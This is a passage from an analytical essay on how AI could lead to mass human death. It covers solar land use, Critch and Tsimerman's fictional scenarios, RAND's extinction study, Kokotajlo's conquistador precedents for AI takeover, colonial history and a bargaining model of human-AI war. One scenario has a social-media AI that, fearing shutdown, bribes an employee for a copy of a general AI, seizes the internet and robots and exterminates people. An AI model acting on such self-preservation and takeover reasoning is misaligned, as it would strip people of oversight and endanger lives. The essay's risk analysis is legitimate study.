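or 350,000 square kilometres, about the size of Germany. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, so demand would have to grow 46-fold to cover it. That is between five and six doublings.

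Machines account for only part of present demand, though. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which would need some 4,700 square kilometres of panels. If only their demand grew, it would have to rise about 3,400-fold, or nearly twelve doublings. The time this takes depends mostly on the rate of growth:

| Growth in demand per year | Years to cover all cropland, if all electricity use grows | Years, if only data centres grow |
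|---|---|---|
| 3% | 129 | 275 |
| 15% | 27 | 58 |
| 100% (doubling) | 5.5 | 12 |

At 3 per cent a year, close to the recent growth of world electricity use, the danger is more than a century away. In 2025 the International Energy Agency expected data centres' electricity use to grow by about 15 per cent a year until 2030. Doubling every year would require robots that build mines, factories and more robots with hardly any human help, as they do in several of these stories. Builders would then cover half of all cropland with panels in the final year. Two years before the panels covered all cropland, three-quarters of it would still be growing food, and people might see the panels as a local nuisance.

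Food would become too expensive for the poor long before the last field disappeared, so the first deaths would come earlier than the figures in the table indicate. But those figures are based on the unlikely assumption that panels would go on cropland before anywhere else.

### What could keep land for food

Deserts and other barren land cover about 28 million square kilometres, more than all cropland, and deserts get more sun. If companies used this land first, they could meet 80 times present electricity demand without using any cropland. The extra land would postpone the loss of the last cropland by 34 years if demand grew at 3 per cent a year, but by only a year and a half if demand doubled every year.

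Nuclear reactors need far less land than solar panels, but they give off heat. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, and the machines that use the electricity turn it back into heat. If reactors supplied 46 times today's electricity, they would release about 480 terawatts of heat, or almost 1 watt for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is about a third of humans' warming effect on the climate as of 2019. Three more doublings of electricity output would warm the planet about as much as quadrupling the carbon dioxide in the air. Nuclear power could spare farmland for a while, but if output kept growing, the heat would eventually make the land too hot to farm.

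Putting the machines in space would avoid both problems, because panels there take no farmland and most of the heat never reaches the ground. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to test AI chips on two satellites in early 2027. Whether this saves anyone depends on launch prices, because a company that cares only about cost will build on farmland as long as that is cheaper than building in orbit.

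Governments can also forbid converting farmland to other uses. China has a long-standing policy of keeping at least 1.2 million square kilometres as farmland, and in 2024 Italy banned most new ground-level solar panels on agricultural land. Such laws can keep land in farming even when another use would bring in much more rent, and they wouldn't have to cover much of the world to keep everyone fed on a mostly plant-based diet. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robot voters could repeal them. Giving robots the vote is therefore more dangerous than paying them a wage, whether or not they should be allowed to own property.

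Human ownership of land would protect fewer people. A family that owns its plot can refuse to sell it and can eat what it grows, and the world has more than 570 million farms, most of them small and family-run. But many of those families have no registered title, so a government could easily take their land. City dwellers own almost no farmland. If most landowners rented their fields to AI companies, they could afford food from the remaining fields even if it were very expensive, but people without land could not.

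### Robotics companies against governments

The institutional story ends in a worldwide civil war between robotics companies and governments. AI companies first automate their own research. By 2029 they own robots that mine materials and build more robots, so they no longer depend on customers or staff. Governments feel threatened, but in democracies one party sides with the companies and the other with the armed forces, and parliaments can't agree on a law. More authoritarian states take over their robotics firms. Companies elsewhere cite this when they ask for permission to defend their countries.

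Many employees come to trust their employer more than the state to protect them. Those who remain loyal to the state resign, leaving a workforce that sees governments as corrupt and slow. Then foreign spy drones enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. When its own government sends the police, the executives launch a secret cyberattack on that government, hoping to distract it and turn its anger on the foreign power. The government finds out and sends in the military. Robotics firms in other countries take this as a warning, and fighting breaks out in many places at once.

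One company has secretly prepared a biological weapon, along with a vaccine for its own staff. When another firm comes under attack, the first company releases the weapon worldwide and tries to use the vaccine to bargain for safety. The bargaining fails and most people die within months.

This last decision is hard to explain, because a company that wanted to bargain would do better to threaten before releasing anything, while its enemies still have much more to lose. Critch and Tsimerman attribute the decision to desperation, which is possible, but then the deaths of billions in this story depend on one company panicking.

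The story requires private forces that a government cannot disarm. Companies have had armies before. The East India Company had about 200,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army, but the British government took control of its forces after the Indian rebellion of 1857. The Wagner mercenary company marched towards Moscow in June 2023, but its mutiny lasted a day, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later. Both forces depended on a state for money or supplies. A company whose robots could make their own replacements would not depend on one, so the self-sustaining factories matter more to the story than the employees' loyalty. A government could stop the sequence early if it inspected or owned part of those factories while they still needed outside parts.

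Whoever controlled the software updates for robots that companies had already sold could also turn those robots into an army. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

### Two AI systems declare themselves the government

In the story where an AI system intends to kill, people are cautious at first. They let artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at all essential economic work) affect only people who have agreed to it. It may use robots freely inside special facilities, but outside them it has to act through human employees, who carry out instructions all day and know that a robot could replace them. People don't put these limits on narrower systems, such as those that drive cars or run social media, because they assume those systems have no goals.

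Some of the AIs do have goals, because training them to imitate humans has given them something like a human wish to survive. A social-media AI asks a robotics firm for drones and humanoid robots to entertain its viewers, and gets them cheaply as a publicity stunt. Later it realises that people could switch it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, who is both frightened and tempted, and who hands over a copy of a general AI. The social-media AI asks the general AI to take over the internet and to make the social-media AI equally capable. The two then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

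A large minority of people accept the AI systems as a government, including employees of the robotics firm, who know what the machines can do. Most people refuse, and the AI systems help their supporters win the war that follows. Some survivors fall in love with the machines that keep them calm, and none notice when robots have made the economy self-sufficient. The AI systems then use living things, including the remaining humans, as fuel and raw material.

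People die at two points in this story, in the war and in the final extermination, for different reasons. Human allies make the war possible, much as Cosmists do in de Garis's prediction. Without them, the two systems would have to fight using only the robots they already had. The final extermination depends on the self-sufficient economy, because until that exists, killing everyone would also stop the machines.

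The employee who hands over the copy is another weak point. Stronger security at one company might have prevented the disaster, though the AI could presumably have tried someone else. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI systems of the time could not make humanity lose control. They would first need to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, and a judgement about the systems of early 2026 is weak evidence about those of 2030.

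### Automated wars and rehearsed attacks

In the story about states, automation makes countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. They leave the defense of their borders to millions of drones, programmed to retaliate when an enemy crosses certain lines. Leaders tighten these rules to look tough. One automatic response then sets off another, and the drones keep fighting even as their own countries' people die out, until the war has killed almost everybody.

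The catastrophe depends on retaliation that no human can stop in time. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. If a system had responded to such warnings automatically, no person would have had the chance to make that judgment. Countries could keep most of the military benefit of drones and still require a person to approve any attack across a border, but each would have to believe that its enemy was doing the same.

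In the story about individuals, people first use realistic simulated worlds to commit atrocities for entertainment and compete to shock each other. Some come to really want human extinction because they are angry, want to end suffering, or believe AI deserves a fresh start without us. They practise a worldwide attack in the simulator until it works, then carry it out in the real world.

Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, as evidence that such wishes exist, but that movement asks people to stop having children and does not want anyone killed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a better example. It had money, trained scientists and an apocalyptic doctrine, yet several of its attacks failed, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed fourteen people. Many more would have died if the sect had carried out its attacks competently. The story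 therefore depends on a simulator accurate enough for practice to remove such mistakes, including mistakes about how billions of people would react.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND examined whether AI could kill every human. They started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively able to do this, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

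The RAND team looked at three ways an AI might cause human extinction. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI fired every warhead in the world. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill those people too. Deliberately heating the planet was the clearest danger. The team calls it "a true extinction threat" in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, but admits that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

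For any of these plans to work, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without them. In 2025, AI could not keep running without people. According to the RAND team, if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". That prospect should deter an AI that wants to survive, at least until robots can run power stations and chip factories, but it would not deter terrorists or a company in a panic.

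RAND's conclusions are less reassuring about mass death than about extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Critch and Tsimerman would count that as omnicide, though RAND would not count it as extinction. The same distinction applies to starvation. Before farming, the world supported perhaps a few million people by hunting, fishing and gathering. If machines took all the farmland but left forests and coasts alone, over 99.9 per cent of humanity could die and the species might still survive.

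Vermeer also writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for the three methods he studied, but he did not study the loss of farmland or waste heat from an economy that never stops growing. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, allows for accidental disasters, including damage that makes the environment uninhabitable. RAND also argues that people would notice dangerous warming and intervene, which assumes that they would still be able to.

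The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected to RAND's approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. By its figures, the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control with similarly few deaths could exterminate people later, by any method and at any speed. One reader complained that this changed the question, because RAND had set out to examine methods of killing and the Observatory hadn't proposed another one. But Critch and Tsimerman's unintended story includes another method, starvation, which rulers who control the farmland can inflict without any special weapon.

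The Dutch example also shows how much a conquered people's survival depends on what the conqueror wants. Most of the population survived the occupation, but the Germans and their collaborators deported the country's Jews to camps, where about 100,000 died, nearly three-quarters of the Jewish population.

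## European conquest and settlement in the Americas and Australia

In the sixteenth century, Spanish adventurers took over empires of millions of people with a few hundred men, and within little more than a century the population of the Americas had fallen by something like nine-tenths. The Spaniards wanted living subjects who would work and pay tribute, and most of the deaths came after they had won. Settlers who mainly wanted land, as in Tasmania and California, behaved differently. People often leave out these differences and tell a single story in which a more capable party arrives and the residents die.

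### How a few hundred Spaniards won

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of over 200,000, and many of the states under them resented paying tribute. Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades, fought Cortés at first and then joined him. According to *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food and a refuge. Cortés needed it in the summer of 1520, when the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses. Smallpox spread through central Mexico later that year and killed the new Aztec ruler.

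The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, puts Cortés's army for the final assault in May 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up around 1 per cent of their own side. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, the historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives".

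Spain's allies misjudged what they would get. Mexican rulers usually took tribute from the states they defeated and left local politics and religion alone, and Tlaxcala's leaders expected much the same from Spain. But Spain was building an empire that ruled directly. Tlaxcala did secure partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, partly by presenting itself as Spain's most loyal friend and fighting in Spain's later wars.

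In Peru, disease arrived before the Spaniards. *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* (Cartwright, 2016) describes how an epidemic killed the Inca emperor in 1528 and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, was resting at Cajamarca with an army of 80,000 when Francisco Pizarro arrived in November 1532 with 168 men. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed him in the main square and took him prisoner. The Spaniards killed about 7,000 of Atahualpa's followers that day and lost none of their own men. They collected a room full of gold as ransom but still strangled him.

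People the Incas had conquered now saw a chance to be rid of them, and by Cartwright's account nearly half the old empire's population eventually fought for the Spaniards. The Incas learned to counter cavalry by flooding fields and fighting on rough ground, and huge armies besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco and Lima. But the besiegers were mostly farmers, who had to go home for the harvest or let their families starve. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

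### Kokotajlo's precedents for an AI takeover

Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that an AI starting with few resources might be able to defeat humanity with a modest advantage, rather than the godlike technology many people assume it would need. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, he cites Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers, and the states he attacked had cannon of their own. All three men had a tiny share of the world's resources, somewhat better equipment than their enemies and little knowledge of the places they attacked. They also fought their own side. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him.

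In his later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never faces everyone at once. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are effectively in charge.

Critics, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that Albuquerque won without disease weakening his opponents. Barnett thought that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may stop functioning. Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories.

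Both sides of this exchange rely on a figure that covers a whole century. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the first smallpox epidemic killed five to eight million people. That was between a fifth and a third of the population of central Mexico, if 25 million people lived there, which is the highest widely cited estimate. The epidemic did terrible harm in the middle of a war, but the Aztecs still had an army, and Cortés had won over Tlaxcala before it struck. Disease probably mattered more in Peru, where it set off the war over the succession.

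Kokotajlo also says he did not pick only the successes, because the Spaniards had no other American empires of that size to fail against. They did fail against smaller opponents. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survivors reached Mexico eight years later. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. The Mapuche of southern Chile drove the Spaniards off most of their land around 1600 and stayed independent until the 1880s. The Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to occupy, whereas Pizarro could give orders to millions of people through a single prisoner. If that difference explains the results, a world that ran on a few companies' AI systems would be easier to capture than one in which power was spread more widely.

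The precedents apply only if an AI has the goal of taking over. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that the analogy assumes AI systems are misaligned, compete with each other, and in some cases expect to grow weaker relative to their rivals. The conquests also show how much the weaker side can do to prevent its defeat. If Indigenous states had not fought alongside the Spaniards, 1,000 Spaniards could not have taken Tenochtitlan.

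### How many people there were

Nobody counted the population of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Scholars work backwards from tribute lists, reported army sizes, ruins and later censuses, and they have reached wildly different totals. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, reviews estimates that run from Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million to Henry Dobyns's 90 to 112.5 million, with William Denevan's 53.9 million in between. Livi Bacci (2005), in *La catastrofe non era un destino*, suggested 30 or 40 million. More recently, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates and arrived at 60.5 million. By 1650 about 5.6 million native people were left, which gives these results:

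| Estimate for 1492 | Population | Fall by 1650 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 33% |
| Livi Bacci | 30–40 million | 81–86% |
| Denevan | 53.9 million | 90% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 91% |
| Dobyns | 90–112.5 million | 94–95% |

Few researchers now accept the lowest figure. By any of the other estimates, the population fell by at least four-fifths, so the dispute is mainly about how many tens of millions of people that was.

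Estimates of Mexico's native population in 1519 vary almost as much, from 4.5 to 25.2 million. According to the Royal Society of Canada's *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion*, it reached its lowest point, about 730,000, in the early 1620s and then slowly recovered. Newson estimates that Peru's native population fell from about 9 million to 600,000 by 1620.

### Disease, forced labour and hunger

Since the 1970s, most historians have attributed the population decline mainly to "virgin soil" epidemics, in which diseases spread among people with no earlier exposure to them. Koch and colleagues take this view. A rival explanation puts more weight on war, forced labour, hunger and falling births, with disease as one cause among several. Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022) report in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* that scholars still intensely debate which explanation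 fits better.

The physical evidence is thin for a catastrophe on this scale. Researchers announced the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas only in July 2026, after recovering them from two people buried in northern Chile, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026). Archaeologists have not yet identified a colonial mass grave of smallpox victims. Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) suggests that the graves may still be undiscovered or that too few people may have been left to dig them.

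Mexico's worst epidemics may not have been smallpox. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that the outbreaks of 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people, and they suspect the cause was native fevers carried by rodents and worsened by extreme drought. Ancient DNA has since provided evidence for a form of salmonella instead.

Comparing places gives the best argument that disease alone was not enough to cause the population collapse. Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, notes that the Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before the first smallpox epidemic reached them in 1518. In Peru, civil wars did the most damage during the first two decades of Spanish rule. The Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. Many of them lived in Jesuit missions, where they had land and some protection from slave raiders.

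Newson explains how colonial rule could make an epidemic worse. The Spanish crown gave colonists the right to take labour and tribute from particular groups of native people, often with little supervision. Men drafted from scattered villages were brought together to work and carried infections home. Officials moved people into larger towns, where diseases spread more easily. Births also fell, because epidemics killed adults of child-bearing age and left widows and widowers who struggled to find new partners in small communities.

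A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an epidemic kills 30 per cent of a population every 25 years, and that between epidemics the population changes at a yearly rate g. After a century and four epidemics, the share left is

(0.7 × (1 + g)^25)^4.

| Yearly change between epidemics | Fall over a century |
|---|---|
| 1% growth | 35% |
| No change | 76% |
| 1% decline | 91% |

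The same epidemics can therefore reduce a population by a third or by nine-tenths, depending on whether people can farm, marry and feed their children between outbreaks. It is hard to say what share of the collapse disease caused, because the epidemics and living conditions worsened each other's effects.

The collapse is also evidence against the idea that people are safe as long as somebody needs their work. The Spaniards badly needed native labour, but an individual colonist could gain by working people to death, since others bore much of the loss. Where native workers ran out, as in the Caribbean, colonists replaced them with enslaved Africans. A need for workers protects particular people only if they are hard to replace. In 1542 the crown did ban the enslavement of native people and regulate their labour, partly from conscience and partly because it was running out of workers. Colonists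 often broke these laws, but Newson thinks that the laws spared later-colonised regions a disaster as complete as the Caribbean's.

### Tasmania from 1803

British colonists reached Tasmania in 1803, when perhaps 4,000 to 6,000 Aboriginal people lived there, though estimates vary widely. The next year, soldiers at Risdon Cove fired on a large group of them, killing somewhere between three and about fifty. Even so, violence was only occasional for nearly two decades. The colonists were few and depended heavily on kangaroo meat. Some traded flour, tea and dogs with Aboriginal people, while sealers on the coast bartered for women or abducted them.

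In Tasmania, the spread of sheep farming brought settlers and Aboriginal people into conflict over land. During the 1820s the colonial government granted settlers most of the open grassland, which was also the best hunting ground. The settlers numbered about 24,000 by 1830. Aboriginal people attacked shepherds and raided huts for food, often in revenge for killings or abductions, and groups of colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night. Between 1824 and 1831 this conflict, known as the Black War, killed more than 200 colonists and probably 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Shepherds and stockmen, many of them convicts, did much of the killing.

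The colonial government in Tasmania did not plan an extermination, but it did not prevent one. In 1828 Governor George Arthur declared martial law, which allowed soldiers to shoot Aboriginal people in the settled districts. From 1830 he paid colonists £5 for each adult they captured alive and £2 for each child. That October he sent some 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a long line to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but they captured only two. The settlers kept the land even though the colonial secretary in London warned that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government.

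A lay preacher, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded most of the survivors to come in peacefully. The government sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of disease. In 1846 several survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with Arthur and kept their side of it. The following year the government moved the last 47 back to the Tasmanian mainland. Thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from other families, many of which began with women who lived with the sealers.

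### California from 1846

California's native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873, according to UCLA's summary of the historian Benjamin Madley's book *An American Genocide*. Many native people were already working on ranches when the United States seized California from Mexico, and they became miners after the discovery of gold in January 1848. That summer the military governor estimated that native people made up more than half of the roughly 4,000 gold miners.

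Within a few years, settlers in California no longer needed native workers. The number of newcomers rose from about 14,000 in 1848 to over 200,000 in 1852, and white miners drove native competitors out. Mining silt ruined salmon streams, and cattle ate the seeds and acorns that native people lived on. When hungry people killed cattle, settlers attacked whole villages.

Madley counted 370 massacres between 1846 and 1873 and estimated that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 people, according to USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*. Vigilantes killed at least 6,460 of them, and state militia expeditions at least 1,342. The US Army killed most of the others in his lower estimate.

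Officials encouraged the vigilantes. In 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect a war of extermination until the Indians were extinct. Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, which draws on Madley, reports that governors called out or authorised 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861 and that legislators raised up to $1.51 million to pay for them. Congress later repaid much of what the state had spent. Some local governments offered bounties for native people's heads, as Blakemore describes on History.com. Madley calls California's elected officials "the primary architects of annihilation", as quoted in The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide*. Some historians, such as Gary Clayton Anderson, prefer the term "ethnic cleansing" to "genocide".

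Direct killing explains only about 8 to 13 per cent of the fall in population. Disease, hunger, forced labour and low birth rates explain most of the rest, and government policy contributed to these. At the Round Valley reservation, officials expected native workers to live on 480 to 910 calories a day, and at one point on only 160 to 390, while the reservations kept hundreds of cattle that the workers were not allowed to eat.

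Native people in California had almost no legal protection. State law let settlers force them to work and barred them from testifying against white people in court. In 1851 and 1852, federal agents negotiated 18 treaties that promised them large reserves, and many groups moved or gave up land because they believed the treaties were binding. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret until 1905.

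### Wolfe's theory of elimination

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe explained such cases by what the newcomers wanted. Colonisers who want labour have a reason to keep native society going, but settlers come to stay and want the land itself, so native people are in their way simply by living there. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) called this a "logic of elimination". Elimination includes massacre and expulsion, but also assimilation, which Wolfe described in The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism* as getting rid of natives by converting them into settlers. He therefore thought settler colonialism always tended to eliminate native societies but did not always lead to genocide.

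Wolfe (2013) observed that settlers generally begin by trying to get native people to work for them, as in California's first year of gold mining. He named the Andean mines and Australia's cattle stations as exceptions to the usual later pattern.

The cattle stations show what can happen when such an exception ends. For decades, ranchers in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal stockmen, whom they paid little or nothing, and the stockmen's families went on living on their own country. Equal wages came in during the late 1960s, when ranchers were already starting to use helicopters and needed fewer men. Within a few years, many ranchers had dismissed their Aboriginal workers and made whole communities leave their homes. There was no mass starvation, because by then Aboriginal people could claim welfare payments.

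Robin Kelley objected in 2017 that Wolfe's theory fits southern Africa badly, because settlers there took the land but also depended on African labour. Tim Rowse argued in 2014 that it makes Indigenous history too uniform and leaves too little room for different peoples' choices and fortunes. The theory is also difficult to test because it counts both massacres and boarding schools as elimination, though the difference between them is crucial to the question of mass death.

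Fiji is a harder case for the link with labour. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* mentions it as a place where native society accommodated the invaders, though not without harm. Sugar planters did not depend on Fijians, since they brought in some 60,000 workers from India. But from the 1870s the colonial government restricted the sale of Fijian land, and Fijians still own more than 80 per cent of the country. A government that had authority over the settlers and was willing to enforce its rules could therefore protect people whose labour hardly anyone needed.

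### Why the Māori kept better terms

In New Zealand, the British signed a treaty before most settlers arrived. About 540 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. The English text ceded sovereignty to the Crown. Nearly all the chiefs signed the Māori text, which granted the Crown something closer to governorship and let the chiefs keep chieftainship over their lands and possessions.

The Māori had a great deal of leverage in 1840. They numbered perhaps 80,000, compared with about 2,000 settlers. They had owned muskets for decades and built forts that could withstand artillery, and the early towns bought much of their food from Māori farmers. They were also lucky that Britain had just abolished slavery in most of its empire and that a parliamentary committee had condemned the treatment of native peoples in British colonies, including Tasmania.

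The Māori fared worse as settlers became more numerous. Settlers outnumbered them by about 1858. In the wars of the 1860s, up to 18,000 British and colonial troops fought the Māori, whose total population was around 60,000, and the government confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the Treaty of Waitangi as "a simple nullity". By the 1920s, after decades of forced and voluntary sales, the Māori owned less than a tenth of the country's land.

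The Māori still fared far better than the Tasmanians or the native people of California. Their numbers fell by about half, to 42,000 in 1896, mainly because of disease. About 2,000 of them died in the New Zealand Wars. In 1867 they got four seats in Parliament, and all Māori men could vote twelve years before all settler men could. The seats gave them little power at the time but kept Māori demands in front of the government. Since 1975 a tribunal has investigated breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, and the state has paid more than two billion New Zealand dollars in settlements. The Māori population is now close to 900,000.

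The Treaty of Waitangi did little to protect the Māori once Britain could safely break it. Their numbers, guns and forts made conquest slow and expensive, which gave them time to gain a place in the new political system. The treaty became useful again a century later, when they had enough votes and sympathy to get it enforced.

### Would machines behave like settlers?

By Wolfe's reasoning, machines that could do all the work would resemble settlers more than conquistadors, because they would have no use for human labour but might have one for the land. In California, deprivation led to killing, as it does in Critch and Tsimerman's story of unplanned starvation.

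Broken agreements are another reason for concern. The California treaties, Arthur's understanding with the Tasmanians and the Treaty of Waitangi all failed when the stronger side could ignore them without penalty. A promise from an AI system or an AI company could fail in the same way.

The scale of death in the Americas is a poor guide to what machines would do, because disease played such a large part in it and machines do not carry infections by accident. An AI system or its users could release an engineered disease on purpose, but people can try to prevent that, whereas no sixteenth-century ruler could have stopped smallpox.

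People and AI systems also start with much more in common than Atahualpa and Pizarro did. The two men's populations had been separated for at least 15,000 years and shared no language or law, and Atahualpa had little idea what Pizarro was likely to do. AI systems learn largely from human writing, and human courts and governments already have authority over their owners. This is an advantage as long as ordinary people can use those courts. Native Californians also lived under American law, but they could not testify against the people who attacked them.

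The largest difference is that humans design the AI systems that might replace them. The Aztecs had no say in what the Spaniards wanted, but developers can train AI systems to value human life, test them, and decline to build more if the tests go badly. How much this helps depends partly on how well the training works, which nobody can yet guarantee, and partly on who the designers are. Most people have no more influence over an AI company than Tasmanians had over the Colonial Office. The ministers in London did not want the Tasmanians to die out, but they could not control the colonists they had sent to the other side of the world and rewarded with land.

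## War between humans and AIs as a failure of bargaining

Britain and the Māori could both have saved lives and money in the 1860s by agreeing in advance on the division of land that the fighting produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) found almost every war puzzling for this reason. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful split should leave each of them better off. One side may expect to gain more than it loses, and there may be no world government to stop it, but neither fact explains why the two sides don't agree on terms first. Thirty years later, the philosopher Simon Goldstein used Fearon's explanation of why bargaining fails to argue that humans and AIs would be unusually likely to go to war.

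### Why some split should beat fighting

Suppose that two sides dispute something worth 1 in total and the winner of a war would take all of it. One side would win with a probability of 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. The stronger side then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and the weaker side expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful share between 0.5 and 0.7 for the stronger side is better for both. More generally, the acceptable shares for side A lie between

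p − c_A and p + c_B,

where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to each side.

This range exists whenever war is costly, the two sides agree on the odds, neither enjoys gambling, and they can divide what they both want. A throne is hard to divide, but Fearon thought such cases were rare, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions on something else.

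Rational opponents can still fail to agree on a split within the range if they disagree about who would win. If each side in the example felt certain of victory, each would expect 0.9 from fighting, and no split could satisfy both. Talking should correct such mistakes, but both sides have reasons to bluff or to hide what they can do. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It could not convince the Russians of this just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

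### Promises that a stronger side won't keep

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose that humans and AIs dispute resources worth 1 today and 3 over all later years. Humans would win a war today with a probability of 0.5, but if they wait, their chance falls to 0.1. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps everything from then on. By fighting now, humans can expect

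0.5 × (1 + 3) − 0.1 = 1.9.

To keep the peace, the AIs could let humans have all of today's resources. But once the AIs were stronger, they would need to offer only as much as humans could expect from a war at that point, which is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The best peace that the AIs can credibly offer is therefore worth

1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

In this example, humans attack even though a deal could leave both sides better off. If the AIs gave them all of today's resources and a third of later ones, each side would get 2, more than the 1.9 it expects from war. But nothing would make the AIs hand over that third later. The humans fight because they dislike the peace they would have to accept later. They don't expect anyone to attack them, unlike de Garis's Terrans, who strike first to avoid extermination.

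The risk of war depends heavily on the size of the shift in power. If humans' later chance of winning were at least one in three, they could do as well by waiting as by fighting now, and the AIs could avoid war by making concessions. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power are common to several kinds of war, including preventive wars, wars in which striking first brings an advantage, and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever held it.

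A higher cost of war makes attacking less attractive, as with the Terrans' first strike. In the example, the cost would have to rise from 0.1 to 1 before humans preferred to wait.

Historians have found many wars that fit this pattern. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders were more willing to risk war because they thought Russia was growing too strong, though Fearon doubts that this fear alone would have been enough. The theory has trouble with other cases, because a rising side should want to keep the peace while it grows. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war before and during the Second World War. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary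 for war but not sufficient, so predicting any particular war is like predicting a coin toss. Power often shifts without a war, and a theory of this kind can help identify a dangerous situation but not measure how dangerous it is.

### Which AIs could go to war

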